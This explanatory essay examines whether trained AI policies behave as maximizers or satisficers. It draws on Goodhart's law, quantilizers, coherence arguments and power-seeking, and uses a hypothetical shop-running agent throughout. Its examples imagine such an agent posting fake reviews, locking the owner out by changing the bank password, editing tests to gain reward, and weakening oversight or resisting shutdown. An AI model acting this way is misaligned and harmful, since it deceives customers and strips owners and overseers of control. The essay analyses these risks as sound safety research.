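# Whether Trained Neural Policies Behave as Maximizers or as Satisficers

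## Policies, reward and why extremes matter

AI safety researchers disagree about whether trained neural policies behave as maximizers or as satisficers, which is a question of how far they go in pursuit of a goal. A maximizer picks the option it ranks highest, however small the gain over the next one. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level and then stops looking. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume something close to a maximizer, a system that keeps pursuing its objective long after a sensible person would have stopped. Critics reply that ordinary training methods produce less extreme systems. The debate uses several terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its behavior.

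### Policy, reward, return and proxy

Suppose the owner of a small kitchenware shop tells an AI agent to raise the shop's profit, which is currently 10,000 euros a month. The agent can set prices, order stock, write advertisements, pay suppliers and schedule staff.

The agent runs the shop by following a policy, a rule that maps each situation to probabilities of actions. The situation is the text the agent has been given, such as last week's sales or an email from a supplier. An action is the next piece of text it produces, which may be a command that changes a price. Given a report of slow sales, the policy might put a 60% probability on offering a discount and 1% on writing a fake customer review. Even a thermostat has a policy, so it takes further evidence to show that a given policy plans ahead or holds goals.

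Reward is the number that a training process assigns to behavior and uses to update the policy. Because actions have consequences over time, researchers add rewards up into a return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the shop's monthly profit were the reward and γ were 0.9, three months at 10,000 euros each would give a return of 10,000 + 9,000 + 8,100, or 27,100. An optimal policy is one with the highest average return.

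During training, reward makes some behaviors more probable and others less so. Developers usually freeze the network once training ends, so the deployed policy receives no reward while it works. Whether training with reward also produces a policy that pursues reward, or pursues anything, is a separate question.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In chess the two coincide, because a player wants to win and can write that down as a score for the final position. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) contrasts chess with richer settings, where nobody can list the worth of every possible state. The shop is one such setting. The owner wants to earn a living from a business that keeps its customers and employees and stays out of court. Monthly profit is usually a fairly good proxy for this.

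In a good-enough plan, the agent clears out stock that barely sells, raises the price of two popular pans by 5% and switches to a cheaper card-payment provider. Profit rises to 11,000 euros, and the agent reports this to the owner and stops. In an extreme plan, the agent takes the same steps, then posts fake reviews, adds a fee that appears only on the last page of the checkout, cuts the rota until one person covers ten-hour days alone, skips the electrical inspection and files false complaints that take a rival's listings offline. Profit reaches 19,000 euros.

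Both plans satisfy the instruction, because raising profit does not require maximizing it. The two sides disagree about which plan a trained policy chooses when the instruction allows both. If the owner had written "maximize profit at any cost", choosing the extreme plan would mainly show that the agent follows orders. The agent's abilities don't settle the question either, because an agent that could write convincing fake reviews may never write one.

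### How developers train a language-model agent

Developers usually build such an agent in four stages, though they vary the details and often interleave the later ones.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing. This is imitation learning, since the network learns to reproduce recorded behavior. Given the start of a story about a struggling shopkeeper, a pretrained model continues it roughly as people who write such stories would. Fine-tuning on examples works the same way, but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts, typically requests paired with good answers.

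In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers one answer rises smoothly with its score minus the other's. Training then shifts the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself a proxy and can go wrong in odd ways. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips that showed progress toward the key, the learned reward credited the progress itself, and the resulting policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

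In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task such as repairing a program, an automatic check decides whether the repair works, and the reward depends only on the result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call objectives of this type consequentialist and contrast them with objectives that judge the actions directly, as imitation does. They argue that consequentialist objectives are promising and dangerous for the same reason. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but that ignorance also keeps the designer from foreseeing which strategies will earn the reward. For example, if passing tests is used as the measure of working software, an agent can earn the reward by editing the tests.

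None of these stages has to involve kitchenware, so what the agent does with the owner's instruction depends on how habits from very different tasks carry over. This is one reason the question is hard to settle by theory alone.

### The Goodhart argument

The argument for danger takes its name from Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In premises it runs:

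1. The proxy is imperfect. It omits or misstates something the designers care about.
2. The gap between the proxy and what the designers want grows as the proxy reaches extreme values.
3. The trained system pushes the proxy to extreme values.
4. So the outcome is bad by the designers' standards.

The growing gap between proxy and goal also has theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world of limited resources in which the proxy counts only some of the features that matter. They prove that if optimizing the proxy converges, it converges to a point where every uncounted feature is at its lowest possible value. As long as an uncounted feature is above its minimum, an optimizer can lower it a little and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. In the shop, an employee's rest is an uncounted feature. Customer trust is partly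 protected because it brings in money, but only until betraying it brings in more.

The harm from fully optimizing a proxy depends on the starting state. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example where true value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Full optimization ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start was 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if the start was 2 of each. Neth concludes that proxies fail when the present state is already somewhat balanced, so that losing an uncounted feature altogether would outweigh any gain in the counted ones. Most ongoing enterprises seem to meet this condition.

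Simulations also show that the degree of optimization matters. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized the proxies harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That is common enough to worry about, though most experiments did not show this pattern. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links the result to the proxy's largest errors. As these become more frequent relative to large values of the true goal, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

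The premise about growing gaps often holds, but it has exceptions, which some critics emphasize. The main disagreement is over whether the trained system pushes the proxy to extreme values, as most of the formal work assumes.

An example from Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, shows how the harm from a flaw in an agent's values can depend on how strongly the agent optimizes. The agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's values match on the first three settings, but it gives the crash 1.0. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer whose probability of ending in a state is proportional to the state's starting probability times e^(k × value), where k is the optimizing power. If the four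 settings are equally likely at the start, the crash has a 25% chance at k = 0. Putting these values into the formula gives 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. The average value to people falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, and to roughly half its starting level at k = 10.

Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by what happens as k grows without limit, and they recommend designs that limit optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues likewise analyze an agent that picks the best policy for its proxy. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe proxy would need to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences, while random or simple behavior stays harmless. But they note that in real systems training usually stops early and parameters are then frozen, and that such systems are "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective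 at deployment time." They leave to future work whether these systems act as if they were. Neth also grants that modeling AI systems as utility maximizers is controversial, and sets the controversy aside. The boldest version of the argument is also conditional. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if "pursued to the extreme".

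Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that goal-directed AI systems need not come close to maximizing. Exact maximization is computationally out of reach, so every real goal-directed system falls short of it, and some may fall very far short. She imagines AI systems that work to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan, forecast and weigh their comparative advantage, but they never build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because their training did not give them that pattern of behavior. She adds that if near-maximizers tend to cause serious harm, buyers have an economic reason to prefer less extreme systems. Her argument shows that a useful system can steadily pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it, but not that current training methods produce such systems. Grace says she does not know what kind of system they most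 naturally produce.

### The moderation objection

A more specific case against the claim about extremes appeals to how training works. It grants that the proxy is imperfect and that extremes are dangerous:

1. Training is finite. A run makes a limited number of updates and ends far from the policy with the highest possible reward.
2. Developers stop early. They halt optimization while the results still look good, and they often penalize the policy for drifting far from its pretrained starting point.
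3. Exploration is limited. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy tries, and a policy rarely stumbles on an elaborate extreme strategy.
4. Training begins with imitation. The policy starts from human text, and most people settle for good enough most of the time.
5. So trained policies will tend to reach an acceptable result and stop there, and the Goodhart argument fails at the claim that they push to extremes.

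The objection predicts that the policy will choose the 11,000-euro plan for the shop. Ordinary shopkeepers clear old stock and adjust prices, no training task rewarded sabotaging a rival, and training ended before anything pushed the policy toward stranger behavior.

The standard reply is that each source of moderation wears away as developers train longer or give their systems more agency. The objection still holds if enough of the four sources survive to keep the policy clear of the dangerous region. But a policy can be dangerous without being a perfect maximizer. In the railway example, a k of 10 was already bad.

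Finite training may keep this year's policy to modest plans, but Neth expects optimization pressure to increase if developers keep scaling up computing power. The same limit may not hold for a policy trained with a hundred times the computation. Neth's point about the direction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the added pressure would produce more extreme behavior or make policies do the same ordinary things more reliably.

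Early stopping has theoretical support. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and Marklund and colleagues prove that, for some proxy, a suitably limited amount of optimization pressure does better than none. But Neth observes that designers must notice when true value starts to fall, which is hard if they cannot measure it and harder if the damage arrives late. The shop's owner would see the profits from a skipped inspection months before any fire. Stopping early also gives up capability, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer in a competitive market has a reason to stop later.

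Limited exploration in training does not guarantee that a capable policy will avoid a strategy, because the policy can use strategies it never tried. Human writing describes fake reviews and hidden fees, so a pretrained network can already produce them with some low probability. An agent that reasons before it acts can also combine parts it has encountered separately into a new plan, and longer tasks with more tools give it more chances to do so. How often this happens is an empirical question.

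Imitation may be the strongest of the four sources, and some of the people most worried about maximizers give it considerable weight. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* treats the apparent niceness of current language models as real evidence in their favor and argues that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning. Its pessimism is about future systems unlike today's language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* explicitly limits the threat it describes to "brain-like" systems, roughly reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and excludes language models. For an agent like the shop's, which began as a predictor of human text and then went through outcome-based training, the reply therefore depends on how far the later training overrides the earlier. A little outcome-based training might only make the agent better at what human shopkeepers ordinarily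 do, while a lot of it could make the policy readily choose the 19,000-euro plan.

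## Maximizers, satisficers and other agents that stop short

Suppose the agent in the kitchenware shop raises monthly profit to 11,000 euros and stops. Several kinds of agent would do that, and some of them would have taken the 19,000-euro plan in slightly different circumstances. Decision theorists distinguish these agents by their choice rules. A choice rule determines which available option an agent takes.

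Most of these rules use a utility function U, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher. An option can lead to several outcomes, so the rules usually use expected utility, the average of U weighted by each outcome's probability. Unlike reward, a utility function describes the ranking that the agent's own choices follow, if they follow one.

### The choice rules

In these terms, a maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, whatever else comes with it.

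The idea of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that reaches its threshold, comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices can or do perform the calculations that maximizing requires. His example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before the next comes, so the seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 but rarely has both offers at once. Simon used the word "satisfice" for this behavior in a 1956 sequel.

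Simon suggested that a satisficer's threshold, which he called its "aspiration level" (a term from psychology), rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. An organism that fails to find one can also look for new options, and Simon called it more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its threshold. A satisficer built on this model would raise its threshold as it became more capable, because it would find satisfactory options more easily. Most later writers on AI give their satisficers a fixed threshold, which removes that effect.

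A bounded-utility maximizer has a goal that it can fully meet. For example, U could be 1 if profit reaches 11,000 euros and 0 if it doesn't. Expected utility then equals the probability of reaching 11,000 euros. Profit beyond that adds no utility, but the agent is still a maximizer because it takes whichever option makes reaching 11,000 euros most likely.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples one of the remaining actions in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted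 distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches the best action that has any probability in that distribution.

An agent with side constraints maximizes, but only over options that break none of its rules. Simon took a related distinction from linear programming, a method for planning under limits. A feasible plan stays within the limits, such as the available steel and labor, and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. He pointed out that a planner who requires only that the payoff exceed some amount has turned the payoff into one more limit. So a satisficer treats its goal as a constraint, whereas a constrained maximizer still looks for the option that best achieves its goal within its constraints.

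Finally, a maximizer may be too weak to find the best option. It picks the highest-ranked option among those it considers, which may be a small part of those available. Simon roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and that a player looking only for a good move can get by with examining fewer than 100. A weak maximizer can end up with the same modest plan as a satisficer, but only because it did not find a better one.

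### Two plans for the same target

The shop's owner now asks for something more definite, a profit of at least 11,000 euros next month. Under plan A the agent clears old stock and adjusts prices, which reaches the target with probability 0.97. Under plan B it also takes out a loan in the shop's name, buys up the region's supply of the most popular pan so that no rival can undercut the shop, and changes the bank password so that the owner can't interrupt. Plan B reaches the target with probability 0.999.

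For the quantilizer, suppose that out of 1,000 shopkeepers, one would choose plan B, 99 would choose plan A, and the other 900 would do something less effective.

| Agent | Choice rule | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer | Highest expected profit | Whichever plan earns more on average, or a third plan that earns more than both |
| Bounded-utility maximizer | Highest probability of reaching 11,000 euros | Plan B |
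| Satisficer with threshold 0.95 | Any option with a probability of at least 0.95 | Either plan |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Random draw from the top tenth of shopkeepers' plans | Plan A 99% of the time, plan B 1% |
| Maximizer with side constraints | Best option that involves no borrowing or change of access without consent | Plan A, or a better plan that obeys the rules |
| Weak maximizer | Best option it has thought of | Plan A, if plan B never occurs to it |

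The bounded-utility maximizer chooses plan B for a gain of 0.029, and would do so for a gain of 0.0001, because its utility function doesn't penalize locking the owner out. A designer could add a penalty. A penalty of 0.05 lowers plan B's score to 0.949, and the agent prefers plan A. A penalty of 0.02 lowers the score only to 0.979, and the agent still prefers plan B. So the designer has to foresee the harmful action and also make the penalty large enough.

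The satisficer accepts either plan and takes whichever it finds first. A demanding threshold can leave it with only the aggressive option. If the owner asks to be at least 98% sure, which sounds like an ordinary request, only plan B qualifies.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. He imagined an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, a reasonable agent cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check raises the probability of success a little, so the agent keeps checking and can always use more resources to do it better. The shop's agent might likewise spend the rest of the year auditing its accounts.

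Bostrom's argument works for an agent that responds to arbitrarily small differences in probability and gives no weight to the resources it uses. An agent that treats probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 as equal stops at 0.9999, and so behaves as a satisficer within that range. Real systems calculate coarsely, so they are unlikely to recount endlessly, though even a fairly crude calculation can tell 0.97 from 0.999.

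### What the quantilizer guarantees

Suppose plan B would cost other people 50,000 euros and the other plans nothing. One in 1,000 shopkeepers chooses plan B, so a randomly chosen shopkeeper causes an expected cost of 50 euros. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses plan B one time in 100, for an expected cost of 500 euros. With q = 0.01, it chooses plan B one time in 10, for an expected cost of 5,000 euros.

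Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. Keeping only the top fraction q of a distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times its level under the trusted distribution. This holds for every possible cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. A bounded-utility maximizer has no such guarantee, since it can put all its probability on an action that the trusted distribution would never produce. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that quantilizing also obtains the most utility of any rule that satisfies this limit.

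How much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the agent may cause up to ten times the expected harm of that distribution, which is tolerable if the harm is small but may not be if the distribution includes an ordinary person's worst habits. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad, and when the agent decides repeatedly, because the factors multiply. If an agent quantilizes thirty daily decisions separately, each with q = 0.1, the bound on harms that depend on the whole month is a factor of 10³⁰, which is too large to be useful.

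Taylor gave an example in which individually ordinary actions add up to harm. A trading system either buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution gives each choice a 50% probability. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades would encode a dangerous program. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, with an efficient algorithm that assumes the costs of separate decisions are independent. The trading system violates that assumption, though most real tasks probably come closer to meeting it. The reference entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work first appeared, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

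### Whether satisficers become maximizers

Satisficers face a further objection, which concerns what they might turn into. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of 9 and a utility equal to the number of paperclips, it is content when it is 90% sure of having made ten. "Want" here means only that the agent's rule would select the change. His argument runs:

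1. A satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to the threshold.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function achieves at least as much expected utility as the satisficer, because it always takes the better option and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the threshold, it would also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, which could use that strategy or a better one.
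4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the rewriting may be simple even when the strategy is complicated.
5. So becoming a maximizer will often be the easier route, and designers should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless something rules that route out.

Armstrong allowed one exception to the second premise, for a world in which others penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the first three show only that the change is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. Ease matters only if the agent's search tends to find easy routes first.

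In the discussion under the post, the commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to receive 10. Sally knows she will accept the 9 because it meets her target, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10 and expect an average of 9, which meets her target. BruceyB called the case contrived, and another participant noted that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Such an agent would still behave as a satisficer wherever several strategies met its threshold.

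The strongest reply in the thread was that Armstrong had given his satisficer a maximizer's utility function. Its utility is the number of paperclips, so it always prefers more, and its willingness to stop is a separate restriction that it would be glad to drop. The commenter compared this to modeling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can switch the law off whenever he likes. If the limit is part of the utility function, so that utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the agent gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer. If utility is 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, the agent has a reason to avoid becoming one, because a maximizer would make too many.

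Armstrong answered that this describes a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so the commenter had produced a different agent and the dispute was about words. The commenter largely agreed. The exchange did settle that an agent whose contentment is part of its goals has no reason to make unlimited paperclips, but it may still choose plan B to be surer of reaching the outcome it wants.

A simpler worry in the thread doesn't depend on self-modification. Building a helper that maximizes is often an effective way to meet a target, and the helper may keep going after the target has been met. The shop's agent probably can't rewrite its own network, but it could easily start an advertising program with the instruction to win as many customers as possible, then stop working while the program ran on. Quantilizers have some protection here, as MIRI points out, because a quantilizer avoids handing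 its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. But many shopkeepers already use automated advertising, so this helper would not be very unlikely under a distribution based on them.

In 2015 Armstrong changed his position, writing that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. He described an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent may simply press the button, but it may first write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these options meet the threshold, and the satisficing rule doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. A designer who wants the smallest sufficient action has to build that in separately.

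This criticism seems stronger than the 2011 argument because it doesn't depend on self-modification or on an assumption about what is easy. But it applies to an abstract rule. In an actual system, something determines which acceptable option comes up first, and for a trained policy that is largely its training. A satisficer that considers the plans of ordinary shopkeepers first will nearly always stop at plan A, while one that considers plans in a random order might stop at any acceptable plan. Alex Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers also tend to seek power. His argument depends on how many of the acceptable options involve power.

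### Agents that aim at a level

A satisficer requires expected utility to be "at least" some threshold, which sets no upper limit. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains the problem with an inequality. If one policy has strictly higher expected utility than another, its pass-or-fail grade is at least as good. A maximizer's choice therefore passes whenever any policy passes, whereas much of what a satisficer would choose does not maximize expected utility.

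*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, which Armstrong wrote the same month, proposes adding a ceiling, so that the agent wants its expected utility to lie within a range. Such an agent has no immediate reason to turn into a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range, but it may prefer to avoid some information. Suppose the shop's agent wants expected profit between 10,500 and 11,500 euros and currently expects 11,000. Opening a letter from a supplier will move that expectation to either 9,000 or 13,000. Both lie outside the range, so the agent may prefer to leave the letter unopened. Armstrong found the agent somewhat odd.

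Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a volunteer project called SatisfIA that has developed this approach much further. Its agents have aspirations, which are goals stated as constraints to fulfill. In the basic version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value. It first works out the highest and lowest totals it could achieve from each situation. At every step it picks one action that would overshoot the aspiration and one that would undershoot it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. If a cautious plan yields 10,500 euros on average and an ambitious one 13,000, an agent aiming at 11,000 takes the ambitious plan with probability 0.2. The agent then adjusts its aspiration for the next step. The group proved that this method hits the target on average,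 provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

An agent can meet a target on average while producing extreme outcomes. In the group's example, an agent that must restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The group proposes that the agent select for safety among the policies that meet its goal, since usually very few policies maximize a quantity but a great many reach a given level. This turned out to be hard even in toy problems. In one, an agent had to collect fourteen apples in a week and could harvest at most six a day. One rule for avoiding extreme actions made it harvest at the maximum rate on the first two days, and a closely related rule made it do nothing for four days and then rush.

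Aspiration-based designs show that an agent can pursue a goal competently without maximizing anything about the state of the world, but they are little evidence about how the policies that developers train now behave. The project requires people to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from learning, which rules out using a single large network as the policy. Heitzig and his colleagues began with reinforcement learning and switched to hand-written planning because of problems with the learning algorithms. They also set aside the possibility that an agent might get someone else to maximize.

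### Three questions about any agent

The agents above differ in at least three respects, and evidence about one respect may not help with the others. People often ask whether an AI system is a maximizer or a satisficer, but a single answer would not settle how it behaves.

A profit maximizer has no reason to stop unless searching further costs more than it gains. A satisficer stops when it reaches its threshold. But an agent that stops may still have taken drastic action first. For example, it could lock its owner out on the first morning, reach 11,000 euros and then shut itself down.

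The means an agent will use don't depend only on how ambitious its goal is. An agent with good side constraints might work to increase the shop's profit every day for ten years without ever touching the owner's password, while the bounded-utility maximizer, which has a far more modest goal, changes the password at once.

After a month of plan A, the shop's records would look the same whether a satisficer or a weak maximizer had been in charge. The owner could tell them apart by describing plan B to each agent before the next month began. The weak maximizer would switch to it, but the satisficer would have no reason to, because plan A was already good enough.

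## Does consistent choice make an agent a maximizer?

Some AI safety writers have argued that designers of capable agents cannot choose freely among these rules, because an agent that others cannot exploit must behave like a maximizer. This coherence argument relies on decision theory, not on facts about training. If it worked, the four sources of moderation would hardly matter, since any system capable enough to be useful would become a maximizer however developers trained it.

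### The money pump

Suppose the shop's agent prefers steel pans to enamel ones, copper to steel, and enamel to copper, and will pay 10 euros for each swap to the pans it prefers. A supplier who notices this can swap the agent's enamel pans for steel, the steel for copper, and the copper for enamel. After these three trades, the agent has its original pans back and 30 euros less, and the supplier can start again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

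The agent's circular preferences violate transitivity, which is one of four conditions in a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem covers choices between outcomes and also between gambles over outcomes. In plain words, the conditions are:

- **Completeness:** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
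- **Transitivity:** If the agent prefers copper to steel and steel to enamel, it prefers copper to enamel.
- **Continuity:** If the agent ranks a good month above an average one and an average one above bankruptcy, some gamble between the good month and bankruptcy is worth exactly as much to it as the average month.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers copper to steel, it also prefers a 30% chance of copper to a 30% chance of steel when the other 70% is the same in both gambles.

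An agent that meets all four conditions ranks its options as if by expected utility, for some utility function. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, not that the agent contains it or calculates with it.

Another premise of the coherence argument is that useful agents will be hard to exploit, particularly if they are more intelligent than the people watching them. Shah presents the reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* before criticizing it: if people could spot an inconsistency in a superintelligent agent, the agent could spot it too, so people should expect the agent to look like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people consider such maximizers dangerous, for reasons like those that led the bounded-utility maximizer to lock out the shop's owner.

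Money pumps support transitivity better than they support completeness. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a proposal to train agents that are neutral about when people shut them down. Such an agent has preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Suppose it would rather earn 12,000 euros than 10,000 before a shutdown in June, but has no preference between any June shutdown and any July one. Someone could get it to trade 12,000 euros and a June shutdown for 11,000 euros and a July shutdown, and then trade that for 10,000 euros and a June shutdown. It would end up with 2,000 euros less and the same shutdown time, which it ranks below where it started.

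The agent can prevent this by never accepting an outcome that it ranks below one it has already given up. It would then take the first swap and refuse the second. The pump then fails, but the agent's preferences remain incomplete and no utility function over these outcomes represents them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a wide range of goals would give a capable agent a reason to weaken human oversight, but acknowledges that the argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences.

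### The robot that always twitches

Shah's main objection applies even if an agent meets all four conditions. Take any policy, and write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes U perfectly. By this construction a robot that does nothing but twitch is an expected-utility maximizer, and so is a satisficer that stops at 11,000 euros. (Strictly, U has to stay at 0 forever once the robot departs from its policy. Otherwise the robot might score higher by pausing to repair itself so that it could twitch for longer.)

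Every policy maximizes some utility function, so knowing that an agent does so rules out no behavior. The dangerous agents in the Goodhart argument specifically maximize a function of how the world turns out, such as the amount of profit or the number of paperclips. Shah also points out that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. But he disputes only that intelligence by itself implies goal-directed behavior, and leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed agents anyway.

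The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because an observer has to know what the robot will do before writing the function down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that when it is useful to model something as a maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. That is plausible, but someone first has to show that the model is useful for the agent in question.

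Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah shows what is logically possible, whereas the question is what is probable. Consistency can make some behaviors more common without ruling any out. She also distinguishes an agent's outward behavior from its internal workings. Her example is an assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5.

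An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence optimal. But if the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and merely weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and agents that waste less money have an advantage over it.

Grace expects these pressures to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that stops working against itself pushes harder in one direction. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressures are, and notes that people still choose inconsistently after hundreds of thousands of years. She also expects a corrected agent to resemble the original, so an agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. By the same reasoning, a shop agent that wants a decent profit and a trusting owner,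 but weighs them erratically, would come to weigh them steadily and would have no reason to stop valuing the owner's trust.

Defenders of the coherence argument have a better reply, based on training. If developers grade an agent on later results, a policy that trades goods in circles will score badly, and training will gradually remove any preference for doing so, leaving preferences about outcomes. This may well be right. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further, arguing that very difficult tasks require agents that seek outcomes. But the theorem doesn't establish either claim, so the disagreement is about whether trained agents will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

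### Utility over actions and within limits

Some utility functions attach value to the agent's own actions. For example, an agent could ask at each step what a profit maximizer would do in its place. It gets a utility of 1 for taking that step if the step is legal and doesn't interfere with the owner's access, and 1 for doing nothing if the step fails either test. Any other choice scores 0. This agent is perfectly consistent, and it earns as much as the profit maximizer when the rules allow the maximizer's choice. Its utility function expresses profit maximization with side constraints. The utility has to attach to the current step, because an agent that minimized the total number of illegal acts over the year might forge a document today to prevent two forgeries tomorrow.

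An agent's goals can also cover only a small part of the world. A chess engine chooses among legal moves, and it plays far better than any human without trying to distract its opponent or take over more computers. Clark quotes an older warning by Steve Omohundro that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines, but Omohundro imagined a robot that can act on the world at large.

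A short list of permitted actions isn't always enough. In a tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board, one evolved program won by playing legal moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The shop's agent has a web browser and a bank login, so it can do far more than that program could.

Buyers who prefer restrained agents may lose little performance by choosing them. At roughly human ability, an agent whose only goal is good code should write code about as well as one with more ambitious goals. But training agents on outcomes is often easier. For example, a shop owner sees the profit every evening, while a court may take years to rule that a hidden fee was unlawful.

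A training method called MONA is a partial answer. It rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgment of the action, so the agent gets no reward for a scheme that succeeds several steps later. Developers could also train an unrestricted agent and then train a second agent to copy the first except where the first breaks a rule. That might double the cost, which is a lot for a large training run but not prohibitive. This second method doesn't help if the unrestricted agent is too dangerous to create.

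The case for restrained agents weakens as systems approach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people. Owners will want to give them broader authority, and overseers will find it harder to tell whether an action deceived them. Outcome-focused agents might also outcompete restrained ones, most clearly if the leading systems are far ahead of everyone else and oversight is weak. These are serious reasons to expect agents that go to extremes, but they concern authority, oversight and competition. Restrained and unrestrained agents are equally consistent, so consistency alone does not produce extreme behavior.

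### Why satisficers can seek power too

Even if a maximizer can be harmless, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that an agent that doesn't maximize is safer. In the paper, seeking power means moving to states from which an agent could achieve many different goals, and simply staying alive can count as seeking power.

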